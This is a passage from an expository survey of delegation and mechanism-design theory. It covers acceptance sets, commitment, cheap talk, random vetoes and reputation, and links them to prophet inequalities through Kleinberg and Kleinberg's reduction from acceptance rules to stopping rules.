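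The principal is usually stricter with an agent who has more projects, but Armstrong and Vickers give a counterexample. In it, the agent has two projects with a small probability and none otherwise. The principal's rule matters only when he has two, so she refuses some projects that would benefit her in order to influence his choice between them. If he instead has one more project in every case, he has three with the same small probability but almost always has exactly one. Refusing that one would leave her with nothing, so she should now accept nearly everything that benefits her.

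The principal may also know something in advance about particular projects. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, describe a study by Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston in which mergers differ from the start and the firms bargain over which one to propose. The regulator sets a tougher standard for mergers involving larger partners.

### Why asking for more than one proposal does not help

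So far the principal has only accepted or refused a single project. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she gains nothing by first asking for more information, such as a full list of projects or the number the agent found, if the procedure involves no randomness and she has only the agent's word for what he found.

They define a procedure as a set of messages the agent may send and a rule that assigns each message an outcome, which is either one of the options or the status quo. This definition also covers several rounds of questions, since the agent knows in advance how the principal will reply and can plan all his answers at once. Their Lemma 1 states that for any such procedure, and any best response to it, some single-proposal mechanism has a best response that leads to the same outcome in every case.

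The acceptance set in the proof consists of every option that the original procedure ever selects when the agent plays his best response. Under the new mechanism, the agent proposes the option he would have obtained under the old one. The principal accepts it, so the outcome is the same.

He also could not gain by proposing something else. If he proposes an option outside the acceptance set, she refuses it and he gets 0, which is no more than he was already getting. If he proposes a different option inside the set, some message in the old procedure would have led to that option. He was free to send that message and chose not to, so the option cannot be worth more to him than the one he obtained.

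The safe project is worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent, and the ambitious one is worth 10 to her and 1 to him. Suppose she asks whether the ambitious project is available and promises to adopt it if he says yes, and the safe project if he says no. He always says no because he prefers the safe project. This procedure only ever selects the safe project, so she could have got the same result by announcing that she would accept nothing else.

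The lemma depends on several assumptions about the agent's position:

- He can send any message, whatever he has found. This is what allows the proof to say that he could have obtained another acceptable option before.
- He gains nothing by naming an option he never found, since a penalty leaves him with −1 if the procedure selects one.
- He can always secure the status quo. Otherwise the principal could announce that she will select the ambitious project whatever he says, and an agent who did not have it would be unable to escape the penalty.

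The lemma also guarantees only that *some* best response reproduces the old outcome. An agent who is indifferent between two acceptable options might choose the one worse for the principal.

The principal must also be able to describe the acceptance set in advance. This may be hard for a regulator, who cannot think of every merger that firms might propose. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) studies such a regulator and finds that her best efficient mechanism can work without her describing in advance which mergers she would approve.

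### When the agent can show several projects

Armstrong and Vickers reach the same conclusion as Kleinberg and Kleinberg for a principal who can verify only the project she chooses. If she can easily check every project on a list, the agent can still hide projects but no longer invent them. The messages he can send then depend on what he has found, and the proof of Lemma 1 no longer holds.

For instance, suppose the principal knows that the agent has exactly two projects. She can demand to see both, refuse everything if he shows only one, and pick her favourite, which gives her the full-information benchmark. Armstrong and Vickers doubt she could often do this, because she will rarely know the exact number. A firm might also get around the demand by constructing an artificial second merger, slightly worse than the first for both consumers and profits.

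Letting the agent propose a list of projects makes new rules possible, even when the principal does not know how many projects he has. Guo and Shmaya give the example of a principal who adopts the agent's favourite project if he has at least two, and nothing if he has only one. No acceptance set could do this, because the principal would have to accept a project from an agent with one project if she would accept it from an agent with two. According to Guo and Shmaya, the published version of Armstrong and Vickers's article contains examples in which the principal does strictly better by allowing several proposals.

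How much the principal gains depends on her objective. Guo and Shmaya study a principal who has no prior and wants to limit her *regret*, the difference between the value of her favourite available project and what she gets. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent shows her only one project, worth 1 to him and 1/2 to her. If she accepts it, he may be hiding a project worth 1 to her, in which case her regret would be 1/2. If she rejects it, it may be the only project he has, and her regret would again be 1/2.

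Allowing longer lists does not remove this problem, since the agent can show one project and hide the rest. If the principal cannot randomise, her lowest worst-case regret is therefore 1/2 with or without lists, and she can achieve it by accepting any project worth at least 1/2 to her. Lists help once she can also randomise. Her worst-case regret then falls to 1/4, and the agent never needs to show more than two projects.

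Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, return to a principal who has a prior, and let the agent disclose any of the options he has found. She can verify the options he discloses and may choose among them at random. They assume the possible sets of options are *nested*, meaning that one of any two sets contains the other.

Their solution starts with the payoff the agent would get if the principal knew his set and picked her favourite from it. Where this payoff rises as the set grows, he has no reason to hide anything, and she does as well as if she had known the set. Where it falls, he would rather pretend to have a smaller set. In that case she promises him the same payoff over a range of sets, so that he loses nothing by disclosing more, and chooses the outcome she likes best among those that give him this payoff.

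The principal can therefore sometimes do better than an acceptance set when she can check a list of options and commit to random choices. But Gan and Li's theorem does not replace Armstrong and Vickers's rule, because the sets of available projects are not nested when projects are independent. For example, one firm may be able to carry out only merger A and another only merger B.

The safe and ambitious projects do satisfy the assumption, because the safe one is always available. If the principal knew which projects existed, the agent would get 2 when he had only the safe project and 1 when he had both. His payoff falls as his set grows, so she promises him 1 in either case. She adopts the ambitious project whenever he shows it, and accepts the safe one half the time when he shows it alone. With the ambitious project available half the time, she expects 5.25, compared with 5 under the best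 acceptance set and 5.5 under the benchmark. The improvement comes entirely from randomising, since she could do just as well by letting him propose a single project and accepting each with the same probability as before.

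## Commitment: why the rule must bind the principal when she would rather break it

All the rules described so far assume that the principal keeps her promises. In the example with a safe and an ambitious project, every rule that earns her 5 or more requires her to refuse the safe project at least sometimes. Once the agent has proposed it, refusing lowers her payoff by 1 with no benefit in return, because he has already made his choice.

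Suppose she announces that she will accept only the ambitious project, but nothing holds her to it. The agent can work out that she will accept the safe project if he proposes it, since 1 is better than 0. He therefore proposes it every time, and she earns 1 instead of an average of 5. By keeping her word, she would lose 1 in the half of cases where only the safe project exists but gain 9 in the other half, so commitment would raise her average payoff by 4.

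In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the principal is tempted by projects that would benefit both parties but fall below her minimum. If she cannot commit, she accepts every project that benefits her. In the example where she cares only about v, this lowers her payoff by less than 2% when the agent has one project on average, but by about 30% when he has ten. Commitment is therefore worth more when the agent usually has several projects to choose from.

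Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Delegated online search* that a principal usually benefits from restricting herself in advance. The agent's best response to a fixed rule can leave her better off than she would be in any equilibrium, where each party's behaviour is the best response to the other's.

### Asking for advice instead

In Holmström's model, a principal who cannot commit can still ask the agent about the state and then decide for herself. His answer is cheap talk, which means that it does not directly affect his payoff or bind her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the agent reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. If she took precise reports at face value, he would exaggerate them to get his own ideal decision.

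In the standard example with a bias of 0.2, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for states below 0.1 and "high" for the rest. The principal responds with the average state in the interval, which is 0.05 or 0.55. When the state is exactly 0.1, the agent's ideal decision is 0.3, halfway between the two, so he is indifferent. In lower states he prefers 0.05, and in higher states 0.55. Her expected loss is

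(0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608.

A third message would not work. For the agent to be indifferent at each boundary, each interval must be 4b (here 0.8) longer than the one below it, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1. Once the bias reaches 1/4, not even two fit, and the principal learns nothing from asking.

| Bias b | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cheap talk |
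|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.3 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

With N messages, the loss from cheap talk is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. If N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², the loss under full discretion. So in this example, whenever the agent's advice conveys any information, the principal would do better to let him decide. Advice becomes worthless once the bias reaches 0.25, but full discretion remains better up to a bias of about 0.289. Beyond that, she does better to ignore him and choose 1/2.

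*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the more general result that a principal prefers delegating to communicating unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. An agent with full discretion uses everything he knows, but his decision is off by his bias. When he only advises her, he withholds information because she tries to correct for his bias, and losing that information can hurt her more than the bias itself. The size of the bias matters only relative to the range of possible states. If the states ran from 0 to 2, full discretion would remain better up to a bias of about 0.577.

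Whether delegation does better than communication can change with how advice reaches the principal and whether the agent has to choose what to learn. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior more willing to reveal information, and for some degrees of conflict delegation then does worse than communication. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* studies an expert who decides what to investigate. He finds out only which action is best for him if he has the authority to decide, but may gather information equally useful to both sides if he must persuade someone else.

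### Partial commitment

Delegation itself requires commitment. With a bias of 0.2, an agent who chooses 0.5 reveals that the state is 0.3, and the principal would then like to change the decision to 0.3. If he expects her to do this, his choice is only a message, and the game becomes cheap talk.

The principal may be able to commit to part of a rule. Suppose she can eliminate some decisions in advance, perhaps by selling the equipment they require, but still chooses among the rest herself after hearing the agent's advice. If she keeps only 0.29 and 0.71, the agent recommends 0.29 in states below 0.3 and 0.71 in higher ones. She follows his advice because the average state is 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so the recommended decision is always closer than the other to what she wants.

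The principal's expected loss is 0.0392, compared with 0.0608 under ordinary cheap talk and 0.04 under full discretion. Both remaining decisions are higher than she would choose on the same information, which makes the agent more willing to admit that the state is low. By removing options, she gets most of the improvement over cheap talk that the optimal cap would give, while keeping the right to decide.

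Krishna and Morgan's 2008 article *Contracting for Information Under Imperfect Commitment* studies a different kind of partial commitment, in which the principal can commit to payments but not to decisions. Kleinberg and Kleinberg cite it as an exception to the usual assumption that she cannot pay for particular proposals.

### Accepting a proposal with some probability

A principal who can commit to a lottery can raise her expected payoff from 5 to almost 5.25 by accepting the safe project with a probability just under 1/2. The gain depends on how much the agent values the ambitious project. If it were worth only 0.01 to him, she would have to keep the probability below 0.005 to keep him proposing the ambitious project, and her expected payoff would be less than 5.0025. In the example from *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, the two projects are worth 9 and 7 to the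 agent, so the principal can accept his favourite more often. Accepting it half the time raises her payoff from 70 to 71.5, and a probability just under 7/9 would raise her payoff to almost 72.3.

Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, construct two cases that show how much and how little a lottery can help. In both, a safe option worth 1 to each party is always available, while an ambitious option worth far more to the principal is rarely available. If the ambitious option is available with probability 0.01 and worth 100 to her, the full-information benchmark is 1.99, but no fixed acceptance set gives her more than 1.

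If the ambitious option is worth 0.99 to the agent, she can accept the safe one with probability 0.98 and he will still propose the ambitious one when he has it. She then expects 1.97, nearly the whole benchmark. If the ambitious option is worth 0 to him, the best lottery gives her only 1, even when he breaks ties in her favour. As that option becomes rarer and more valuable to her, her share of the benchmark falls towards half. Bechtel and Dughmi show that a fixed rule can already guarantee half in this setting, so lotteries do not improve the worst case.

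They also distinguish these lotteries from drawing an entire acceptance set at random and then applying it. If the agent knows which set was drawn, randomizing does not help the principal, because her average payoff over several sets cannot exceed her payoff from the best of them.

Mistakes also do more harm with a lottery than with a fixed refusal. In the original example, the principal expects 5.245 if she accepts the safe project with probability 0.49, but only 0.51 if she accepts it with probability 0.51, because the agent then always proposes it. To set the probability correctly, she has to know how much each project is worth to the agent, whereas accepting only the ambitious project works as long as that project is worth anything to him.

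### Vetoes decided by lot

Lotteries are more valuable when the agent wants the same thing whatever he knows. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* gives the example of a policy maker whose adviser always gets 2 from an aggressive policy, 1 from a mild one and 0 from no change. One of the two new policies suits the circumstances. Each is equally likely to be the suitable one, and only the adviser knows which is. The policy maker gets 1 from the suitable policy, −3 from the unsuitable one and 0 from no change.

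If she lets him choose, he always picks the aggressive policy and her expected payoff is −1, so without a lottery she does best to change nothing. Suppose instead that she commits to approving the mild policy whenever he proposes it and the aggressive one half the time. Both proposals are worth 1 to him, so he has no reason to mislead her. If he proposes the suitable policy, her expected payoff is 3/4.

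The same article applies the idea to the closed rule in legislatures, under which members can approve or reject a committee's bill but not amend it. In a numerical example where the committee always wants a higher policy, the legislature approves any proposal up to 0.394. It approves a higher proposal a, up to about 0.894, with probability 0.394/a, so the committee risks a veto more by asking for more. A proposal of 0.788, twice 0.394, passes half the time.

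These vetoes are hard to carry out without commitment. Once the adviser has truthfully proposed the aggressive policy, the policy maker knows that it is suitable and would rather approve it than veto it. If he expects her to approve it, he will propose it whether or not it is suitable, and she can no longer trust the proposal.

### Why outsiders find a lottery hard to check

If a principal has promised never to accept the safe project, anyone who sees her accept it knows that she has broken her word. A promise to accept it 49% of the time is harder to check, because a single acceptance is consistent with it. A principal who always accepted it would soon look suspicious, since five acceptances in a row would happen less than 3% of the time under the promised rule. But if she accepted it 60% of the time, an observer would need to see roughly 80 proposals before the difference reached two standard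 errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

She could make the draw in public, although many organisations would find it awkward to reject a good proposal at random. Martellini and Menzio (2023), in *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, allow a public lottery over whether a firm or a labour authority controls hiring. They rule out random decisions about individual applicants, which they acknowledge loses some generality, because when each decision is a definite yes or no, the authority can carry out the rule simply by assigning the decision to one party or the other.

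The principal can sometimes get the same effect without randomising. If a project can be scaled down and the value to each party falls in proportion, approving it at just under half size gives the agent the same incentive as approving it with probability just under 1/2. An outsider can check the size of a budget much more easily than a probability.

### When the principal can change the rule after a refusal

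The one-shot model makes commitment look easier than it often is, because the process ends after one proposal. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li 2023) studies a principal who announces a permitted set of projects each period but cannot commit to what she will permit later. The agent can choose a permitted project, which ends the process, or stay silent and wait for the next period.

Suppose the principal begins by permitting only the ambitious project. If the agent says nothing, she is inclined to conclude that it is unavailable and permit the safe one. An agent who has both projects can take advantage of this by staying silent. He does better by waiting one period for the safe project if his *discount factor*, the weight he puts on a payoff one period later, is above 1/2, because the safe project is worth twice as much to him as the ambitious one.

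Li proves that the principal cannot succeed in equilibrium by holding out longer if the agent is patient enough. As the silence continues, an agreement under her restrictions becomes less and less likely, until she would rather permit every project. In the only equilibrium outcome, she permits every project immediately and the agent takes his favourite, however much their preferences differ.

If she can commit to a schedule, delay helps her instead. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and she permits only the ambitious project now and adds the safe one seven periods later. An agent who has both would get 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, from waiting for the safe project, so he takes the ambitious one at once for a payoff of 1. If her own discount factor is 0.99, her expected payoff is 5 + ½ × 0.99⁷, or about 5.47, close to the benchmark of 5.5.

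If she is only as patient as the agent, the same schedule gives her about 5.24, and the delay acts much like a lottery. The delay does better than a lottery when she is more patient than he is, because waiting then hurts her less than it hurts him. Li shows that a sufficiently patient principal who can commit gets arbitrarily close to the benchmark for any finite set of projects.

The order of moves may also matter. According to Li, a 2022 working paper by Mallick and Teoman studies a game in which the agent proposes a project in each period before the principal accepts or rejects it. Under some conditions, that game has an equilibrium in which she does as well as if she could commit.

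### Laws, procedures and defaults

A private contract between the principal and the agent commits her only weakly, because both gain when she breaks the rule. If she accepts the safe project, she gets 1 and he gets 2. Neither has a reason to complain, so someone else must be able to enforce the rule. For example, a published standard binds a merger regulator more firmly if consumers or rival firms can challenge her approvals in court.

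Organisations can also publish specific criteria before they see any proposals. Braun and colleagues mention a company that fixes the qualifications for a job before asking a recruitment agency to find candidates. If the company later hires someone who lacks those qualifications, the agency and other observers will notice.

Procedures can take some choices away from the principal but may leave the ones that tempt her. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* notes that company boards can usually reject a proposal but not enact one of their own. A board therefore cannot use what a proposal reveals to substitute a decision it likes better, which is the temptation in Holmström's model. The board can still accept a mediocre proposal that it had promised to refuse.

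Dessein found that a principal who keeps the right to veto typically does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. According to the veto article, Marino found vetoes superior under different assumptions about preferences and the prior. In both studies, the principal decides whether to veto after seeing the proposal rather than committing to a rule in advance.

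A veto can be credible if the principal can choose the default, the decision that takes effect when she uses the veto. The article credits Mylovanov with showing that, in that case, the best veto arrangement is equivalent to the best delegation set. In the standard example with a bias of 0.2, she can set the default at 0.8, the same as the best cap. In states below 0.6, the agent proposes his ideal decision. She accepts because his proposal is 0.2 above her ideal and the default is even higher.

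In higher states he would like more than 0.8. If he asks for it, she refuses, because the best cap is also the decision she would choose on average in those states. She is not tempted to break the rule, although she must still be unable to change the default. In project choice this solution is often unavailable, because refusing the safe project leaves her with the status quo, which is worse for her.

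### Repeated dealings and reputation

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss in a firm can delegate decisions only informally, because she can always overturn what a subordinate decides. She delegates through a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings.

Suppose the principal faces the choice between the safe and ambitious projects again and again, with new projects each time. If she ever accepts a safe project, agents stop believing her and she earns 1 in every later round instead of 5. Breaking the rule gains her 1 now and costs her 4 in each later round. With a discount factor of δ, she keeps her word if

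4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which holds when δ is at least 1/5. If the ambitious project were available only 12% of the time, the rule would earn her 1.2 per round instead of 1, and δ would have to be at least 5/6. A reputation is harder to maintain when the rule it protects brings only a small benefit.

The same reasoning applies to a cap. With a bias of 0.2, overruling the agent in a state below 0.6 reduces the principal's loss by 0.04. If this leaves her with the two-message equilibrium in every later round, her loss in each of those rounds rises by 0.0315. She therefore respects his decisions if her discount factor is at least about 0.56.

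Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, find the best arrangement for every degree of commitment, first taking the principal's commitment power as given and then deriving it from repeated play. In the repeated version, a long-lived principal deals with a series of agents who each stay for one period. When the bias is small, a cap is optimal for any smooth distribution of the state. Outsourcing the decision can be optimal only if the principal is impatient enough.

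When the principal faces a new agent each time, reputation can hold her to the rule only if later agents find out what happened to earlier ones. A regulator that publishes its decisions lets them find out, but a manager who approves projects in private may not.

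## Prophet inequalities: choosing well from values that arrive one at a time

A principal who can keep her word still does not know how much of the full-information benchmark an acceptance set can secure. In the example with a safe and an ambitious project, she got 5 out of a possible 5.5, but that share depends on the numbers chosen. Kleinberg and Kleinberg found a general answer in the mathematics of a problem with no agent, in which one person must choose among values that arrive one at a time.

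### Online and offline choice

Suppose someone selling a house receives five offers over a month, and each offer lapses unless the seller accepts it the same day. This seller chooses *online*, deciding on each offer before the next one arrives. A seller who could collect all five offers and then take the highest would be choosing *offline*. Mathematicians call the online chooser a gambler and the offline chooser a prophet, since only someone who foresaw every offer could be sure of stopping at the best one.

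A gambler who knows nothing about the values cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest one. As Livanos explains in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a value a thousand times larger could come right after any early value the gambler accepts, or could have come first if the gambler always waits for the last.

In the usual model, the gambler therefore knows the distribution of each value in advance, but not the value itself. The values x₁, …, xₙ are independent and nonnegative, and x* is the highest of them. The prophet's expected reward is E[x*], the same expression as the full-information benchmark.

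The *prophet inequality* is the result that some stopping rule earns the gambler at least half of E[x*]. It goes back to Krengel and Sucheston's *Semiamarts and finite values* (1977). According to Livanos, their first result guaranteed only a quarter, and they reached one half in later work with D. J. H. Garling. Samuel-Cahn (1984) then showed, in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, that the gambler can secure at least half by fixing one threshold at the start and taking the first value that passes it.

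### Why one threshold secures half

Let the threshold θ be the median of x*, so that the highest value exceeds θ with probability 1/2. Assume for now that no value equals θ. The *excess* of x over θ, written (x − θ)⁺, is x − θ when x is above θ and zero otherwise.

The proof compares both players' rewards with the same quantity. The prophet earns at most that quantity:

E[x*] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺].

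No term in the sum is negative. If the highest value is at most θ, the first term on the right is at least as large. If the highest value is above θ, it equals θ plus its excess over θ, which is one of the terms in the sum. The inequality therefore holds for every possible set of values, so it also holds on average.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's version of this step, the sum in inequality (4) contains x* where it should contain xᵢ. The printed inequality is true, but it counts the largest excess n times, so it is too weak for the rest of the proof.

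The gambler earns at least half of the same quantity:

E[gambler's reward] ≥ ½θ + ½ Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺].

To see this, we can split the accepted value into the threshold θ and the excess above it. The gambler accepts something whenever at least one value exceeds θ, which happens half the time, so the threshold part contributes ½θ on average.

To bound the excess part, we can count the excess of xᵢ only when no other value exceeds θ. The gambler can then accept only xᵢ, and so collects all of its excess. The other values all stay below θ with probability at least 1/2, because all n values do so with probability exactly 1/2. This event is independent of xᵢ, so its probability multiplies the expected excess, and xᵢ contributes at least ½E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]. The gambler also collects some excess when two or more values exceed θ, but we can leave it out of this lower bound.

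A threshold works much like a price. *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a seller with one item who posts a price to customers arriving in turn. If θ is the price, the threshold part is the seller's revenue and the excess is the customer's gain. A high price brings in more per sale but often leaves the item unsold, while a low price often sells it before the customer who values it most arrives. At the median, the item sells half the time and is still there for a late customer at least half the time.

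Other thresholds also work. If the highest value exceeds θ with probability p, the same argument shows that the gambler earns at least

pθ + (1 − p)(E[x*] − θ).

This equals half of E[x*] when p is 1/2, and also when θ is half of E[x*]. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, rewrites the expression as

½E[x*] + (1 − 2p)(½E[x*] − θ).

For any threshold between the median and half the expected maximum, the two factors in brackets have the same sign or one of them is zero, so every such threshold also guarantees half the expected maximum.

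The assumption that the values are independent is harder to drop. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*, note that graduation season may affect the quality of all job applicants at once. They prove that if an unknown common factor multiplies all n values, no stopping rule can guarantee more than 1/n of the expected maximum, which the gambler could get by picking one of the n positions at random beforehand. If an unknown amount is instead *added* to every value, a single-threshold rule that always accepts the last value when it has taken nothing earlier still guarantees 0.41 of the expected maximum.

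### Ties at the threshold

When the values are discrete, the highest may equal the median exactly, so the gambler needs to know whether to accept a value of θ. Samuel-Cahn proved that at least one of two rules secures half: accept values of *at least* θ, or accept only values of *more than* θ. Which rule works depends on the distributions.

Suppose the first value is always 1, and the second is 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The highest value is 1 with probability 0.6, so its median is 1. A gambler who accepts any value of at least 1 takes the first value and earns 1. A gambler who accepts only values above 1 earns 40 on average, close to the prophet's 40.6.

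If the second value is instead 2 with probability 0.1, the median is still 1, but the strict rule has an expected value of only 0.2, compared with 1 for accepting any value of at least 1 and 1.1 for the prophet.

The proof above needs the gambler to stop with probability exactly 1/2. With ties, the "at least" rule may stop more often than that and the "more than" rule less often. Kleinberg and Kleinberg fix this by having the gambler choose between the two rules at the start with a coin weighted to make the overall probability of stopping 1/2. The weighted average of the two rules' expected earnings is then at least half of E[x*]. The better rule earns at least this average, so the gambler can use it without tossing a coin.

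### Why no rule can secure more than half

Suppose the first value is always 1, and the second is a large number H with probability 1/H and otherwise 0. Taking the first value earns 1, and waiting for the second earns H × 1/H = 1 on average. Choosing between them at random also earns 1 on average, so no stopping rule can do better.

The prophet takes H when it comes and 1 when it does not, for an expected reward of

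H × 1/H + 1 × (1 − 1/H) = 2 − 1/H.

When H = 100, this equals the 1.99 in Bechtel and Dughmi's example, which has a safe option and a rare, valuable one. As H grows, the gambler's share falls towards one half, so no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general.

The gambler does worse than the prophet in this example because the sure value comes first. If the risky value came first, the gambler could take H when it appeared and the sure 1 otherwise, and would do exactly as well as the prophet.

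### Better factors for identically distributed values

The tight example uses two very different distributions. If all n values are independent and come from the same distribution, a single threshold can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected maximum.

The gambler lowers the threshold θ until the highest value exceeds it with probability 1 − 1/e. The threshold part of the reward is then worth (1 − 1/e)θ in expectation. The gambler can collect a later value's excess over θ only if he hasn't already stopped. Each value stays below θ with probability e^(−1/n), so he reaches position t with probability e^(−(t−1)/n). This probability is 1 for the first position and falls to slightly more than 1/e for the last.

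The average over all positions is at least 1 − 1/e. Every position has the same expected excess, so only this average matters, and the excess part is worth at least (1 − 1/e) Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]. Adding the two parts gives 1 − 1/e of the upper bound on the prophet's reward. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove the same factor with a slightly different argument and show that no single threshold can do better in general.

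Ties matter more here. *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (2024) cites Samuel-Cahn's result that, if ties are possible, a single threshold without randomisation guarantees only half the prophet's expected value, even when the values are identically distributed. For example, each of 100 values might be 10,000 with a probability of one in a million and 1 otherwise. The prophet expects about 2. Accepting any value of at least 1 earns about 1.01 on average, and accepting only values above 1 earns about 1.

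The gambler can do better by accepting each 1 with probability 1/100. The gambler then accepts a value about 63% of the time, and that value averages about 2, so the expected reward is about 1.27. If the distributions have no ties, the gambler doesn't need to randomize, because they can set the threshold so that any desired share of the values passes.

Thresholds that fall over time do still better. A gambler looking at the first of five offers has four more to come, and should accept the first only if it is very good. The gambler should accept the last offer whatever its value, because nothing follows it. The right threshold at each point is the expected value of continuing, which the gambler can calculate by working backwards from the last offer.

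Suppose each of the five offers is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The last is worth 0.5 on average, so the gambler should accept the fourth if it is above 0.5. With two offers left, the gambler expects ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625, which becomes the threshold for the third. The same calculation gives thresholds of 0.695 for the second and 0.742 for the first.

| Rule for five offers between 0 and 1 | Expected reward | Share of the prophet's |
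|---|---|---|
| Median of the maximum, 0.871 | 0.468 | 56% |
| Threshold passed with probability 1 − 1/e, 0.819 | 0.575 | 69% |
| Half the expected maximum, 0.417 | 0.699 | 84% |
| Best single threshold, 0.585 | 0.738 | 89% |
| Falling thresholds: 0.742, 0.695, 0.625, 0.5, 0 | 0.775 | 93% |
| *Prophet* | 0.833 | 100% |

The median does poorly in this case because it leaves the gambler with nothing half the time. A threshold with a good worst-case guarantee is not necessarily a good choice for a particular distribution.

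Across all distributions, falling thresholds secure about 0.745 of the prophet's reward. The exact factor α is the solution of

∫ dy / (y(1 − ln y) + 1/α − 1) = 1, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

According to the 2018 survey by Correa and colleagues, Robert Kertz proved in 1986 that no rule can guarantee more than this factor, but a rule that achieves it for every distribution did not appear until 2017. That rule sets the probability of accepting a value at each position and raises it from one position to the next. The probabilities depend only on n, and the gambler uses the distribution only to turn them into thresholds.

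### When an adversary chooses the order

When the distributions differ, the guarantee depends on how the values are ordered. Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, prove that a gambler who chooses the order can secure 0.745 of the expected maximum, less than 0.0005 below the limit for identically distributed values. The best guarantee they list for a random order is 0.688. If an adversary chooses the order, the guarantee falls to one half.

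Adversaries also differ in what they know. *Oracle-Augmented Prophet Inequalities* (2024) describes an offline adversary, who knows only the distributions when choosing the order, and an almighty adversary, who first learns all the values and any random choices the gambler will make. The almighty adversary matters for delegation because an agent also sees every option before proposing one, and may prefer the acceptable options that are worst for the principal.

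Against a single threshold, the almighty adversary does most harm by showing the smallest value above θ before any other value above θ. The gambler then always ends up with the worst acceptable value. Even so, the median threshold still secures half:

E[reward in the worst order] ≥ ½E[x*].

*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* stresses that the worst order is taken inside the expectation, so the adversary can pick a different order for each set of values.

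The proof given earlier covers this case unchanged, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg remark that it does not depend on the order of the values. In any order, the gambler receives at least θ whenever some value exceeds θ, and takes xᵢ whenever it is the only value above θ.

Livanos's version of the proof depends more heavily on the order. He multiplies the expected excess of each value by the probability that the gambler reaches it, which is valid only if the value does not affect that probability. An almighty adversary can violate this condition. If two values exceed θ, the adversary shows the smaller one first, and the gambler never reaches the larger one.

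The factor 1 − 1/e has the same weakness. In the example with 100 values, the adversary can put the 10,000 last whenever it occurs. The gambler who accepts each 1 with probability 1/100 reaches it about 37% of the time, so the expected reward drops from about 1.27 to about 1, half of what the prophet expects.

Falling thresholds can do even worse. Suppose the five offers are 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1, and the adversary shows them in that order. With the falling thresholds in the table, the gambler narrowly refuses each of the first four and has to take 0.1. A gambler with a single threshold of 0.585 would get at least 0.6 from the same offers in any order.

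## How an acceptance rule imitates a stopping rule: Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee

Kleinberg and Kleinberg made the resemblance between the agent and the almighty adversary precise. They showed that the principal gets exactly the same payoff from an acceptance set as a gambler gets from a matching stopping rule, so a prophet inequality also gives a guarantee for delegation.

### From the agent's ranking to an order of arrival

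Suppose the agent has found four options, and the principal has promised to accept anything worth at least 6 to her.

| Option | Value to the principal, x | Value to the agent, y | Place in the order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 1st |
| B | 7 | 6 | 2nd |
| C | 12 | 4 | 3rd |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4th |

The agent likes A best but proposes B because the principal would refuse A. Suppose a gambler sees the values 3, 7, 12 and 5 in that order and takes the first one that is at least 6. The gambler passes over the 3 and takes the 7, which is also B.

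The same reasoning works for any options and any acceptance set:

1. Give each option an arrival time that falls as y rises, such as t = e^(−y). The agent's favourite then arrives first.
2. The agent proposes the acceptable option with the highest y.
3. This option has the earliest arrival time of all the acceptable ones.
4. A gambler who watches the options arrive in this order, and takes the first acceptable one, therefore gets the same option.

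The principal's expected payoff is thus the same as the gambler's. The order of arrival just describes the agent's ranking, since he sees all his options at once and she sees only the one he proposes. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe the principal and agent as jointly constructing the stopping rule, because she sets the test and his self-interest determines the order. A theorem about choosing among options as they arrive therefore applies to delegation, even though neither the principal nor the agent chooses that way.

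Some stopping rules have no counterpart among acceptance sets. The translation covers only *oblivious* rules, which judge each value by its size and arrival time and ignore everything that came before. The falling thresholds for five offers are not oblivious, because the gambler has to know whether an offer is the second or the fourth. A principal can't tell whether a proposal is the agent's second favourite or his fourth. At most she can observe y and let her threshold depend on it. A single threshold on x requires neither the ranking nor y, so it carries over directly.

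The order of arrival may also be related to the values. Bechtel and Dughmi consider options for which x + y is constant, so a better option for the principal is worse for the agent. The agent then always proposes the acceptable option the principal likes least, just as the almighty adversary would. The median threshold's guarantee still applies, because it holds for any order.

Abdi and colleagues simplify the calculation with a lower bound that depends only on the principal's own values. If every option is worth something to the agent, he proposes an acceptable option whenever he has one, so in the single-choice case the principal gets at least the value of the worst acceptable option.

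### The three guarantees

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's Theorem 4, an agent draws n options independently from one distribution of pairs (x, y), where x and y are nonnegative. Each of the theorem's three parts gives a different guarantee.

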